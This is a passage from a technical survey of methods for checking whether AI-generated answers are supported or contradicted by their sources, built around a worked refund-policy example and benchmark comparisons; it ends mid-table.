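The first section gave the false claim that passengers can make the refund request after departure. A question to test it could be "When can passengers make the request?", and the source's answer is "before departure". The mismatch shows that the claim is wrong about the timing. The question-answering model receives only the question and the source, so the wrong answer cannot influence it. By contrast, the checker in Cattan and colleagues' method, described earlier, receives each question together with the answer under test.

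Comparing the answers by shared words would treat "10 euros" and "ten euros" as partly different, so Q², a metric from 2021, compares them with an entailment classifier instead. QuestEval also generates questions from the source and answers them from the summary, which comes closer to measuring how much of the source the summary covers.

Combining the comparisons can hide a small but serious error. In an example from Honovich and colleagues, a news report said that French police had interviewed the politician François Fillon and his wife over claims that she was paid for fake work. The summary changed this to claims that she "worked illegally". Most of the questions had the same answer in both texts, so Q² gave the summary a high score. The method is also slow. Laban and colleagues measured 20 to 40 documents per minute for two question-based metrics and about 430 for SummaC on the same hardware.

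For the refund claim, the question would be "How much does a passenger get back for a standard ticket?" The phrase "35 euros" does not appear on the page. The model can return "45 euros", "10 euros" or "no answer", and any of these would count against the claim even though it is correct.

### The first common comparison

Before 2022, researchers tended to test each new metric on a single task. They mostly reported how well its scores correlated with human ratings of whole systems, which does not show how often the metric judges an individual text correctly. Honovich and colleagues ran 12 metrics on 11 datasets covering summaries, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrases. They converted the datasets to a single format that labels each text as either consistent with its source or not.

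ROC AUC is the probability that a metric scores a randomly chosen consistent text higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one, so random guessing gets 50%. On the nine datasets that counted towards the average, an entailment classifier with 11 billion parameters reached an average ROC AUC of 81.5%, SummaC 81.4% and Q² 80.7%. The next best metric reached 72.2%. Averaging the three leading scores for each text raised the result to 86.0%, so the entailment and question-based methods made partly different mistakes.

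All three metrics did worse on sources longer than 200 tokens, including SummaC, which was designed for long documents. They also missed some of the same errors. For example, one source explained that "philately" is the English version of a French word, and all three metrics passed a text that called it a French word.

### Small models trained for the task

*MiniCheck* tackled two weaknesses of the earlier classifiers, which often did not check every fact in a claim or combine facts from different sentences. Both steps are needed in an example about airlines, where the claim is that some airlines regard weather and labour problems as beyond their control, but that experts disagree. In the source interview, the expert says "Weather, I understand" and objects only to the excuse about labour. The interview supports three of the claim's four facts, but a reader can tell that it doesn't support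 the fourth only by connecting the expert's remark with the airlines' argument.

Real errors of this kind are expensive to collect, so the researchers had GPT-4 construct them. Their first method starts with a claim, which one model splits into atomic facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. If the fact is that a refund costs 10 euros, the pair could be "A refund costs the same as a seat change" and "A seat change costs 10 euros". GPT-4 then writes a document that paraphrases all these sentences without stating the conclusion. The claim and this document form an example of a supported claim.

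To make an unsupported example, GPT-4 rewrites the document without one of the sentences, after a check confirms that the remaining sentence and the claim's other facts do not support the fact in question. The same claim then appears in the training data with both labels, paired with documents that differ in a single piece of information. A model trained on such pairs cannot do well just by checking whether the claim and the document share a topic or a few words.

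The second method starts from a document written by people. GPT-4 summarises each third of the document in one sentence. The program then deletes the document's sentences one at a time and checks which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. It also tests each summary sentence against the other two thirds, where support is likely to be indirect.

The two methods produced about 7,000 examples each, and the researchers added 21,000 difficult entailment pairs from an existing dataset. On a sample of 80 examples, the labels matched the annotators' agreed verdicts about 79% of the time, compared with 85% to 88% for individual annotators. Even with imperfect labels, the data raised the model's average balanced accuracy from 59.9% to 74.7%. Careful construction also mattered, since a model trained on summaries into which GPT-4 had simply inserted errors did worse than chance on held-out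 examples from the first method.

Those averages come from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that the same researchers assembled from ten datasets and later extended to eleven. Its claims come mostly from model-written summaries, search-engine answers and chatbot replies, and human annotators labelled them. The errors are ones that models or writers really made. Each checker must use the same threshold on every dataset.

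In the original comparison, MiniCheck with 770 million parameters scored 74.7% and GPT-4 scored 75.3%. AlignScore scored 70.4%, the simpler version of SummaC 67.9%, and QAFactEval, a question-based metric, 66.5%. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, verifying a response with GPT-4 can easily cost more than ten times as much as producing it.

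MiniCheck is better trained for the refund claim than any method in the older families, provided that both sentences fit into one input. However, it outputs only a score, so it can't write out the subtraction. It could accept either 35 or 40 euros, since both amounts fit the page's topic and wording.

*ThinkCheck* (2026) suggests that reasoning before giving a verdict helps small models considerably. Its one-billion-parameter model, trained to write out its reasoning first, scored 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact, but only 57.5% without the reasoning. MiniCheck-7B, a later version with seven billion parameters, scored slightly lower, at 77.4%. On scientific claims, the smaller model scored 64.7% and MiniCheck-7B scored 50.0%, the level of guessing. When training rewarded only correct format and correct verdicts, the small model drifted towards accepting claims that reused the document's phrasing.

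### Prompted judge models

A judge model needs no special training. The evaluator gives it a prompt containing the source, the claim and an instruction to decide whether the source supports the claim. In the simplest version, the evaluator asks for a one-word verdict. Alternatively, the evaluator can ask the model to quote the relevant passages and then reason from them before deciding. For the refund claim, a judge that has quoted sentences 4 and 52 only has to subtract 10 from 45, which any recent model can do. It should accept 35 euros and reject 40. If it overlooks sentence 52, a human reviewer can see from the missing quotation where the check went wrong.

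Quotations and explanations make a model's verdicts easier to audit, but not necessarily more accurate. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked several large models to explain themselves before deciding and found little or no effect on accuracy. Longer reasoning did help. In their tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 76.8% with its reasoning mode off and 84.4% with it on.

Showing a judge examples of hallucinations that people have annotated can also improve it, as Tamber, Bao and colleagues found in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*.

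When all claims share one source, the evaluator can also save money by submitting them together. *MiniCheck* reports that GPT-4 was about as accurate judging every sentence of a dialogue summary in one call as judging them separately. The cost fell from $16.70 to $6.72. The summaries were short, so the result may not hold for an answer with dozens of claims.

### How the families compare now

Si and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison. They used a version of LLM-AggreFact from which other researchers had removed ambiguous and mislabelled items, and added HoVer, a dataset of claims that require combining several facts. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, so their figures are not comparable with the balanced accuracies above.

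| Checker | Type | News summaries (AggreFact-CNN) | Several facts combined (HoVer) | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | Entailment-style classifier | 45.7 | 73.3 | 75.6 |
| MiniCheck-7B | Small trained model | 70.0 | 74.9 | 80.7 |
| FaithLens | Small trained model that explains its verdict | 84.9 | 82.9 | 86.4 |
| GPT-4o | Judge model, 2024 | 62.3 | 73.6 | 76.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | Judge model, 2025 | 74.1 | 82.6 | 83.0 |
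| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | Judge model, 2025 | 86.8 | 80.0 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | Judge model, 2025 | 87.9 | 82.9 | 86.1 |

FaithLens, the researchers' own model, has eight billion parameters and writes its reasoning and an explanation before its verdict. Training rewarded it separately for correct verdicts and for explanations that enabled an untrained model to reach the correct verdict too. Its lead of 0.3 points over GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much, but checking about 1,200 claims cost $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the table probably understates what the best judges can do.

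The judges have a clearer advantage in a test on summaries by newer models. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) labelled 2,044 summary sentences, some of them written by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*. On the sentences with a clear label, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 82.5% and MiniCheck-7B 60.8%. InFusE, a method based on entailment classifiers, had 46.8%, slightly worse than guessing. GPT-5 caught 71.0% of the sentences that the source contradicted or did not support, while MiniCheck-7B caught 25.7%.

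The comparison may be somewhat biased in GPT-5's favour. The labels were rechecked because of disagreements between the annotators and five models, including GPT-5, so some labels may have been changed to match its verdicts. That is unlikely to explain a gap of over 20 points. Reasoning again seems to account for part of the gap, since DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, reached 79.3%, while DeepSeek-V3 reached 60.4%.

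News summaries remain a difficult part of LLM-AggreFact. *GauntletScore* (2026), which breaks a claim into parts and checks each part with more than one independent checker, reports that the six systems with the highest overall averages on the public leaderboard score only 63.9% to 67.8% on AggreFact-CNN. The best score on AggreFact-CNN is 76.45%. Each "claim" is a whole summary, which averages 58 words and contains many facts to check, though the articles are not unusually long, at about 560 words. The scores are also noisy because only about 56 of the 558 test summaries are unsupported, so catching one more of them raises balanced accuracy by almost a full percentage point.

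*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) attributed only 7.3% of checkers' errors on a cleaned set of claims to numbers, compared with 47.1% to a missed detail in the claim and 36.8% to misread evidence. The low share for numbers may reflect the choice of test claims more than the checkers' ability. Google DeepMind (2024) excluded tasks that could require mathematics or complex reasoning from the FACTS Grounding test described in the first section. Anyone checking answers about prices, deadlines or accounts can expect more numerical errors than these benchmarks contain.

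### Choosing a test for each claim

Most claims in an answer are close paraphrases of the source, and a classifier that uses little compute can check those. *HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) reserves explicit reasoning for the rest. GPT-4o splits a summary into claims of about a sentence each and sorts them into three groups: extractive claims, which the source directly confirms or refutes; inferential claims, which require reasoning from the source; and opinions and general truths, which the system ignores.

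Each extractive claim goes to two light classifiers, one of them MiniCheck, and fails only if both reject it. For an inferential claim, GPT-4o first collects supporting facts and gives a preliminary verdict. It then writes what the researchers call a natural program, a numbered argument in ordinary language in which each step names the steps it depends on. The model checks the argument step by step and corrects the verdict if it finds a mistake. For the refund claim, the program could read:

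1. A standard ticket costs 45 euros (sentence 4).
2. The company returns the ticket price minus 10 euros (sentence 52).
3. By 1 and 2, the refund is 45 − 10 = 35 euros.
4. By 3, the source supports the claim.

With 40 euros in the claim, step 4 would fail, and a reviewer could see why.

On five of the LLM-AggreFact datasets, the system averaged 74.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 72.6% for GPT-4o alone and 76.1% for MiniCheck-7B. Sorting the claims helped, since the average fell to 67.2% when all of them went to the light classifiers and to 72.6% when all of them went through the reasoning steps.

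Oomen and colleagues argue that the method is strongest where many claims are inferential, but their results support this only weakly. On a set of Wikipedia claims, 58% of them inferential, it beat MiniCheck-7B by 0.7 points, a difference of a few claims out of 358. On a set of BBC summaries where half the claims were inferential, it scored 3.3 points lower than MiniCheck-7B. This may be partly because one of its prompts includes instructions not to be pedantic and to reject only claims that are "clearly, strongly refutable", which could let through claims that the source never mentions. The method also needs several model calls per claim, and a claim sorted into the wrong group gets the wrong test.

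*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) passes a claim to a frontier model when the cheap checker's confidence is low. This avoids sorting claims by type, but it depends on the checker having low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. If the checker misjudged the refund claim with high confidence, the claim would never reach the frontier model.

### How much inference counts as support

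Evaluators must decide which inferences to allow before any test can judge inferred claims correctly. Ding and colleagues draw the clearest distinctions. A sentence is explicitly supported if the source entails it and contains an equivalent for every event, relation and state in it. It is implicitly supported if the source entails it but leaves at least one of these unstated. It is "out-dependent" if it follows only when the reader adds a fact from outside the source. Knowledge of the language does not count as outside knowledge.

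In their data, 61% of sentences were explicitly supported, 13% implicitly supported and 9% out-dependent. One out-dependent sentence credits the golfer Jack Nicklaus with six wins at the Masters Tournament. The source mentions only his six green jackets, so a reader has to know that the winner of the Masters receives one. A golf fan would call the sentence supported and other readers might not, which makes the "ordinary hearer" test of Rashkin and colleagues harder to apply in practice.

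Honovich and colleagues accept only information from the source and reject any addition, even a true one. The prompts in *HalluTree* also allow elementary facts that are not about the source's subject. In one of their examples, the source dates the first synthesis of aspirin to 1897, and the claim is that this happened over a century ago. Supporting the claim requires the current year, which the source does not give.

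A sensible rule for grounded answers is that the source must supply every fact about its subject, while the reader may supply arithmetic, the calendar, unit conversions and word meanings. Under this rule, the 35-euro claim and the aspirin claim are supported. The Masters claim is true but unsupported, and an evaluator may want to record it separately from invented claims.

The rule also exposes assumptions that look like arithmetic. Suppose sentence 52 read only "The company charges a fee of 10 euros for refunds." The calculation 45 − 10 would then assume that the company refunds the full fare before deducting the fee, but some companies keep part of the fare. The claim should count as unsupported, because a passenger would rely on an amount that the company has not promised on the page.

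Judge models do not yet apply such rules reliably. Ding and colleagues gave them the definitions, but the judges still identified few of the out-dependent sentences and labelled most of them as supported, probably because they filled the gap from their own knowledge. A prompt that requires a quotation for every fact about the subject would make such gaps easier to see. The judges' "explicitly supported" verdicts were more dependable. When GPT-5 also had access to the web pages that the annotators had used, it gave this verdict to over 60% of the sentences, and fewer than 4% of those were unfaithful. An evaluator could accept those automatically and have people check the rest, which involve most of the inference.

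## Telling a contradiction from missing support

Most of the tests in the previous section would give the same label to claims D and E of the refund answer. But the source contradicts D (requests after departure), while it neither supports nor contradicts E (payment within a week).

### Why many detectors merge the two labels

In *ETRACER*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute the merging of contradictions with missing support to the design of earlier tools. Some tools, such as those in *TRUE*, only test for support. SummaC and AlignScore could in principle detect contradictions, but they reduce their results to one consistency score. Test datasets rarely separate the two either. Chu and colleagues compared four datasets for checking answers against retrieved text, and none had a label for contradictions.

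A score can count contradicted and unsupported sentences alike even when the judge model labels them separately. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had a judge mark each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or free of factual content, but their score was the share of factual sentences marked as supported. The FACTS Grounding test also merges the unsupported and contradictory labels.

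Contradictions are also rare, which makes them hard to train on and measure. In 700 human-written answers, Chu and colleagues' annotators found 4,565 pairs in which a source sentence supported an answer sentence and only 94 in which it contradicted one. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) reports 72 contradictions among the 800 pairs of a standard entailment test.

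### Harm to the reader and ease of noticing

Merging the two labels would lose little if both errors did similar harm, but either can be the more harmful one. Claim D can cost a customer the refund, while claim E may only mean a longer wait. But if a medicine leaflet gives no dose for children, an answer that invents one could do far more damage than a publication date that the source contradicts, even though the dose is only unsupported. The label is therefore a better guide to whether a claim is false than to how serious the error is.

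Readers also have to check the two errors differently. A tool can show the reader the passage that a claim contradicts, but an unsupported claim has no such passage, so the reader has to search the whole source to confirm that the information is missing.

Merging contradictions with missing support leaves readers to notice contradictions on their own, and a study by Chu and colleagues suggests they often don't. The researchers asked 30 people to decide whether to use each of 35 answer sentences as written. For 20 of the sentences, the source contained both supporting and contradicting evidence, so the right decision was to reject them. Participants rejected them 27.9% of the time when they had only the documents and 23.4% when a tool highlighted supporting evidence, a difference that could be due to chance. When the tool also highlighted contradicting evidence, they rejected them 51.9% of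 the time.

The highlights came from human annotations, so a real detector would probably help less. Still, readers missed most contradictions when nobody pointed them out, which is a good reason for a tool to report them separately.

### How reliably people apply the labels: SciHal 2025

Separate labels are of little use if people cannot apply them consistently. In *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content*, Li, Palfi and colleagues (2025) provide data on this from a competition they organised. The dataset has 4,592 claims from answers to 488 questions in five fields. The answers came from Scopus AI, a research assistant by the publisher Elsevier that draws on the abstracts of scientific papers. To obtain enough errors of each type, the organisers had a language model insert errors into 65% of the claims before experts labelled them.

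The first task used three labels, which correspond to supported, contradicted and unsupported. The second task split these into eight. The table shows how common each label was and how well two experts agreed on it, measured by an F1 score, with one expert's labels taken as the truth.

| Main label | Detailed label | Share of claims | Agreement (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Entailment | 38.7% | 0.62 |
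| Contradicted | Opposite meaning | 15.4% | 0.40 |
| Contradicted | Misinterpretation, including overstatement | 10.8% | 0.27 |
| Contradicted | Wrong name | 5.6% | 0.26 |
| Contradicted | Wrong number | 2.9% | 0.50 |
| Contradicted | Missing information, such as a dropped condition | 2.1% | 0.04 |
| Unsupported | On the abstracts' topic | 20.3% | 0.31 |
| Unsupported | On another topic | 4.1% | 0.14 |

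One expert labelled every claim. If a language model disagreed with the first expert's label, a second expert also labelled the claim, and a third then decided the final label. The agreement figures cover only these claims, which are the harder half of the data. The first two experts gave the same main label to 55% of them, with a kappa of 0.297.

Merging contradicted and unsupported would barely improve the experts' agreement beyond chance. In the organisers' table of paired verdicts, merging them raises raw agreement to 65% but kappa only to 0.301, because two people agree by chance more often when they have fewer labels to choose from. Only 22% of the disagreements were between contradicted and unsupported, and in the rest one expert considered the claim supported. When both experts thought a claim lacked support, they chose the same one of the two labels 73% of the time. Most disagreements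 in this data were therefore about whether a claim was supported, a distinction that the merged label keeps.

The boundary between the labels "contradicted" and "unverifiable" is still unclear in places. Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*, found that experts gave very similar claims different labels. When a claim added information absent from the abstracts, experts sometimes called it contradicted and sometimes unverifiable, even when their written reasons were nearly identical.

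The best system in the first task, by Schopf and colleagues, had a weighted F1 of 0.62, which is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, weighted by how many claims have each label. Four teams tied for the best score in the second task, at 0.47. The low scores partly reflect the difficulty of the test claims, which all came from the harder half, where the two experts' labels match each other with a weighted F1 of only about 0.54.

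Schopf and colleagues combined three small fine-tuned entailment models and scored 0.60 on the half of the test data used during the competition. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.49 and GPT-4o scored 0.43, both with only a prompt. The prompted models applied the definitions they were given, while the fine-tuned models could learn the annotators' habits, including inconsistent ones. The fine-tuned models may therefore have scored higher as much because they imitated the annotators as because they were better at identifying contradictions.

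DeepSeek-R1's score fell to 0.44 with a prompt that required it to split each claim first. According to Schopf and colleagues, it tended to fail a claim over one unsupported detail, whereas the annotators looked at the overall meaning. But the definitions in the splitting prompt also listed overgeneralised or overstated claims as possible contradictions, which those in the simpler prompt did not, so the splitting may not be the only cause of the drop.

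Overall, the evidence favours recording the two labels separately. An evaluator can merge them later, but would have to check the claims again to split a merged label.

### When two texts contradict each other

In logic, two sentences contradict each other if they cannot both be true. de Marneffe and colleagues considered this too strict for ordinary texts and required only that the two be extremely unlikely to be true together. Their example is "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally". Each could have sold the other a boat, but a reader who saw these sentences in two reports of a sale would conclude that one report was wrong.

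For a claim to contradict its source, the two texts must also describe the same event or thing. Suppose a source says Pluto's moon is about 25 miles across, and a claim says the moon Titan is 5,100 kilometres across. The numbers differ, but the texts are about different moons, so the claim is unsupported rather than contradicted. A detector that tests only for support gives the right result even if it treats the two moons as the same, because the source doesn't support the claim either way. A contradiction detector that makes the same mistake wrongly reports a contradiction.

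Two texts are less likely to describe the same event when events of that kind are common. In an example from de Marneffe and colleagues, one text reports that a bombing near Beiji killed five Iraqi soldiers on a Friday, and the other says that three died on Saturday in an attack near Adhaim. Such attacks were frequent at the time, so these were probably separate events. By contrast, "President Kennedy was assassinated in Texas" contradicts "Kennedy's murder occurred in Washington", because there was only one assassination.

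De Marneffe and colleagues assume that matching descriptions refer to the same thing unless something suggests otherwise. This assumption is safer for grounded answers than for two unrelated news reports, since the answer is supposed to be about the source. But it becomes risky when a search returns pages about several people or products with similar names.

Filtering out pairs that seemed to describe different events raised the precision of a 2008 system from 55.1% to 61.9% and lowered its recall from 32.9% to 31.7%.

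### Hard cases

These invented examples apply the three labels to claims near the boundary. The exercise example is adapted from one by Li and colleagues.

| Source | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The fee is 9.80 euros. | The fee is about 10 euros. | Supported |
| The fee is 9.80 euros. | The fee is 12 euros. | Contradicted |
| Sale tickets are not refundable. | Sale tickets are refundable. | Contradicted |
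| (Group tickets do not appear.) | Group tickets are not refundable. | Unsupported |
| Refunds are available only before departure. | Refunds are available at any time. | Contradicted |
| Exercise combined with a balanced diet lowers the risk of heart disease. | Exercise alone lowers the risk of heart disease. | Unsupported |
| Some of our tickets are refundable. | All of the company's tickets are refundable. | Contradicted |
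| In 2024, the fee was 10 euros. | The fee is now 15 euros. | Unsupported |
| The morning train was late. | The evening train was on time. | Unsupported |
| The company does not give refunds. | Refunds arrive within a week. | Contradicted |

de Marneffe and colleagues collected 131 contradictions from news, Wikipedia and other real texts, and mismatched numbers were the most common type, at 29%. Their system treats numbers as ranges, so "over 100" is compatible with "200". The same approach works for rounding, since "about 10" covers 9.80 but not 12. Without "about", the answer depends on context. If a fee is 9.80 euros, "The fee is 10 euros" is close enough in casual conversation but wrong on an invoice.

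**Negation.** A detector has to identify what a "not" applies to. "Not all tickets are refundable" contradicts "all tickets are refundable" but is compatible with "some tickets are refundable". A claim can also deny something the source never mentions, as in the group ticket example. Such an omission does not normally contradict the claim, but a list presented as complete rules out anything not on it.

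**Dropped conditions.** Li and colleagues count a claim as contradicted if it omits a condition and so gives a wrong or incomplete understanding of the source. A narrower rule seems better. A claim that omits a condition also covers cases where the condition isn't met. It is contradicted if the source rules those cases out, as "only before departure" does, and unsupported if the source doesn't mention them. In the exercise example, the source doesn't say what exercise does without the diet, so a claim that omits the diet is unsupported.

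The broader rule was hard to apply. The experts who labelled first marked 105 of the harder claims as missing information, but the second experts agreed on only four and considered 37 supported.

**"Some" and "all".** Readers of a refund policy will take "some tickets are refundable" to mean that not all are, even though the sentence would strictly still be true if all were. A company whose tickets were all refundable would have no reason to write "some". This inference fails when the writer knows about only part of a group. If researchers report mercury in some of the lakes they have tested so far, the claim that all the lakes contain mercury is unsupported.

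A source's figure for 2024 does not contradict an answer's different figure for today. If the source gives no date, readers will normally assume its figure is current, so a different figure for today does contradict it. An answer can also wrongly present an old figure as current. If a source says that 258 people had visited the International Space Station as of May 2022, and the answer gives that number without the date, the source does not support it as a figure for today.

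News reports produce many such cases because counts change. One report said that an explosion in Qana killed more than 50 civilians, and a statement said that an investigation had found "28 confirmed dead thus far". De Marneffe and colleagues label the pair contradictory. Both could be true if the investigation was unfinished, so "unsupported" seems the better label.

**Denied assumptions.** The claim that refunds arrive within a week assumes that the company gives refunds. If the source says it doesn't, the source contradicts the claim. Philosophers disagree about whether a claim with a false assumption is false or neither true nor false, but on either view it cannot be true. A checker that only looks for sentences about payment times will miss this contradiction. It is easier to catch if the splitter also extracts the assumption, "The company gives refunds", as a separate claim.

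### Searching for contradicting evidence: TREC BioGen 2025

In these examples the checker already has the relevant text. *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, by Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, describes a task in which systems also had to find the text. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology organises TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems.

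In Task A, systems received 194 sentences from answers to 40 medical questions, along with abstracts already known to support them. For each sentence, systems had to search 26,805,982 abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, for up to three more that supported it and up to three that contradicted it. The organisers considered the contradicting abstracts more important and asked for them to be listed first.

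Seven teams submitted 24 sets of results, called runs. To score them, the organisers had Llama-3.3, an open-weight model by Meta, label each pair of sentence and abstract, and treated its labels as correct. The table shows the best runs and the organisers' baseline.

| Run | Support F1 | Contradiction F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CLaC, LLM_NLI_BM25 | 67.74 | 4.57 |
| InfoLab, task_a_run6_A | 67.23 | 14.15 |
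| InfoLab, task_a_run2 | 53.41 | 15.67 |
| Organisers' baseline | 44.34 | 4.67 |

The best run for support was therefore among the weak ones for contradictions, and even the best contradiction score was below 16. Experts also assessed 244 abstracts for ten of the questions, using one run per team and the baseline. In their assessment, the two best runs had a precision of 68.33% for support when partial support counted. For contradictions, the baseline did best, with a precision of 8.33% and a recall of 10%.

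A system could fail to find the right abstract, or find it and misjudge it, so these scores don't measure how accurate a checker would be if it were given the source. Many of the sentences may also have few abstracts that contradict them, since the sentences came from answers that experts had curated.

Task B asked systems to write answers with citations. One of its measures is the citation contradict rate:

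citation contradict rate = citations that contradict their sentence / all citations.

In the expert assessment, the contradict rate ranged from 1.09% to 6.53%. The run with the lowest rate performed poorly, with only 29.38% of its citations supporting their sentences. A system can keep its contradict rate low by citing irrelevant papers, so the rate is informative only alongside the share of supporting citations. Gupta and colleagues note that in a fact-checking task, where the aim is to find contradicting evidence, a high rate could indicate success.

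The Task B results also raise doubts about the automatic scoring. Experts and Llama-3.3 both assessed 17 of the runs, and Llama-3.3's contradict rate was lower for 15. For one run, the experts' rate was 6.53% and Llama-3.3's was 0.51%. If Llama-3.3 also missed contradictions in Task A, some of the abstracts it marked as wrong may have been correct finds.

### Showing evidence on both sides

Chu and colleagues' system, eTracer, works on text that has already been retrieved. It compares every answer sentence with every source sentence and scores each pair +1 for support, −1 for contradiction or 0 for irrelevance, with no score for "uncertain". The scores form a grid with one row per answer sentence. A row of zeros means that the answer sentence is unsupported, and a row with both +1 and −1 means that the source sentences conflict.

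Earlier classifiers usually process each pair of answer and source sentences separately. eTracer puts the whole answer and the whole source into one input, with a marker after each sentence. Its 395-million-parameter model builds a numerical representation of each marker that reflects the surrounding text, and a small classifier labels each pair using the representations of its two markers. The system can therefore detect a contradiction that only becomes clear from several source sentences together.

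Because natural contradictions were rare, annotators wrote most of the ones in the dataset. They produced 1,205 explicit pairs, for example by adding a negation or changing a fact, and 2,041 implicit pairs that require inference. On the test set, eTracer's F1 for contradictions was 89.2%. An otherwise identical version that judged pairs separately reached 70.0%, and Qwen3-235B, a much larger model prompted with seven examples, reached 85.6%. For support, eTracer's F1 was 75.6%, slightly below Qwen3-235B's 78.1%.

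The high contradiction score may partly reflect how the data was made. The annotators' contradictions were in paragraphs that formed separate documents, so the model could have learned to recognise those documents. When Chu and colleagues shuffled the source sentences, the score fell to 70.4%. They attribute the drop to the loss of connections between sentences, but shuffling would also have broken up the inserted paragraphs. The natural contradictions in the test set are better evidence, though there are only 24. eTracer identified 18 of them, and the version that judged pairs separately identified one.

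*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) presents a statistical method that returns one set of passages that may support a claim and another that may contradict it. The method aims to include at least one correct passage in each set whenever the retrieved text contains one.

An entailment classifier gives each passage a support probability p. The method then needs calibration claims for which the supporting passages are known. For each of these claims, it takes the supporting passage with the highest p and computes A = 1 − p. It sorts the n resulting values from lowest to highest and uses the value at position *k* as its threshold:

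k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

where α is the share of misses that the user accepts. With 99 calibration claims and α = 0.10, *k* is 90. If the 90th value is 0.60, the support set for a new claim contains every passage with a support probability of at least 0.40. The method builds the contradiction set in the same way from contradiction probabilities.

If the search found a passage that truly supports the new claim, the support set includes such a passage at least 90% of the time, provided that the claim and its passages come from the same kind of data as the calibration claims. One of Jenkins and Cardei's examples is the claim that there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on a certain date. Two versions of a Wikipedia paragraph give 40,625 and 40,627, and the method puts the first in the support set and the second in the contradiction set.

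The method bases its verdict on the two sets. If only one set contains passages, the verdict goes to that side. If both do, the method compares the strongest passage from each and abstains unless one leads by more than a chosen margin. It also abstains if both sets are empty. An abstention can therefore mean either that there is no evidence or that the evidence is balanced, and a user has to look at the sets to tell which.

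The guarantee covers the sets but not the verdict. On VitaminC, the dataset with the coronavirus example, the sets contained a correct passage for 92.1% of claims with supporting evidence and 92.9% of those with contradicting evidence. Reaching those rates required a very low threshold for inclusion, a support probability of about 8%. On FEVER, another fact-checking dataset, the rates were 83.3% and 81.5%, below the 90% target. The verdicts on FEVER were 80.2% accurate, about the same as the 80.5% from following the single strongest passage.

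The method did worse in a small test with real retrieval. A model answered 60 questions and split its answers into 194 claims, of which 142 had no evidence for or against them in the retrieved passages. The method should have abstained on all 142, but it abstained on none. Most of the 194 claims were remarks about missing context, unlike the claims used for calibration, so the method might do better on a normal set of answers. Even so, its abstentions should not be relied on to label claims as "unsupported".

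### When the sources disagree

If a company's help page gives a refund fee of 10 euros and its terms of service give 15, an answer that says "10 euros" agrees with one page and contradicts the other. The definition of "contradicted" does not work if the evaluator treats both pages as one source, because they cannot both be true. The evaluator has to compare the claim with each page separately and then decide what a good answer would have done.

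Cattan and colleagues argue that the right kind of answer depends on why the sources disagree. They had annotators examine the search results for 458 questions and sort them into five groups, each with its own expected kind of answer.

| Relation between the sources | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | The Titanic set sail on "10th April 1912" or in "April 1912" | A direct answer |
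| Complementary information | Public transport is faster than driving in some places but not in others | A combined answer, not framed as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | Fasting is, or is not, advisable for people with diabetes | A neutral account of the disagreement |
| Outdated information | 35, 37 or 38 countries have legalised same-sex marriage | The most recent figure, perhaps with a mention of older ones |
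| Misinformation | A television season began on 4 April 2017 or, wrongly, on 30 May | The correct date only |

Apparent conflicts can also disappear with more context. Search snippets about when Toyota "first came" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that the dates referred to different events in the company's history. The same-event condition was therefore not met, and a checker given only the snippets would wrongly report a contradiction.

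An answer can be well grounded and still handle a conflict badly. With a standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode had a grounding score of 96.2%, but only 68.3% of its answers were of the expected kind. On conflicting opinions, only 36.2% were, often because the answer presented one view or strongly favoured it. That share rose to 73.3% when the model first had to identify the type of conflict. A judge model made these assessments and agreed with people on 89 of 100 examples. The questions came from datasets chosen as likely to produce conflicts, so the results do not measure how often ordinary searches have this problem.

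In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) tested how conflicting sources affect answers about medicines. They gave five models PubMed abstracts and compared the answers with official Australian leaflets. Answers based on the abstracts that contradicted each other most shared fewer words with the leaflets than answers based on the abstracts most relevant to the question. The paper reports an average drop of 18.2%, but its table shows about 12%. Most of that 12% may have a cause other than contradiction, because answers based on the least contradictory abstracts also shared fewer words with the leaflets, and those based on the most contradictory abstracts scored only about 4% lower still. Word overlap with a leaflet is also a weak measure of whether an answer is right.

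If the terms of service are newer than the help page, the answer should give the refund fee as 15 euros, and the evaluator should not count the conflict with the help page as an error. If neither page has a date, the answer should report both amounts and where each one appears. Each page can then support what the answer says about it, even though the two pages disagree.

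## Turning claim labels into a penalty

After a checker has labelled every claim, a formula combines the labels into one score for the answer. The formula determines how much a contradiction lowers the score, and whether it does so more than a claim the source doesn't mention. The formula also matters to developers who choose or train models by their scores, because some formulas reward guessing, while others make saying very little the safest way to score well.

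### Four rules applied to one answer

The refund answer from the first section contains three supported claims (A, B and C), one contradicted claim (D, that passengers can make the request after departure) and one unsupported claim (E, that the money arrives within a week). The table shows its scores under four simple rules, both as written and with either D or E deleted.

| Rule | Calculation | Full answer | Without D | Without E |
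|---|---|---|---|---|
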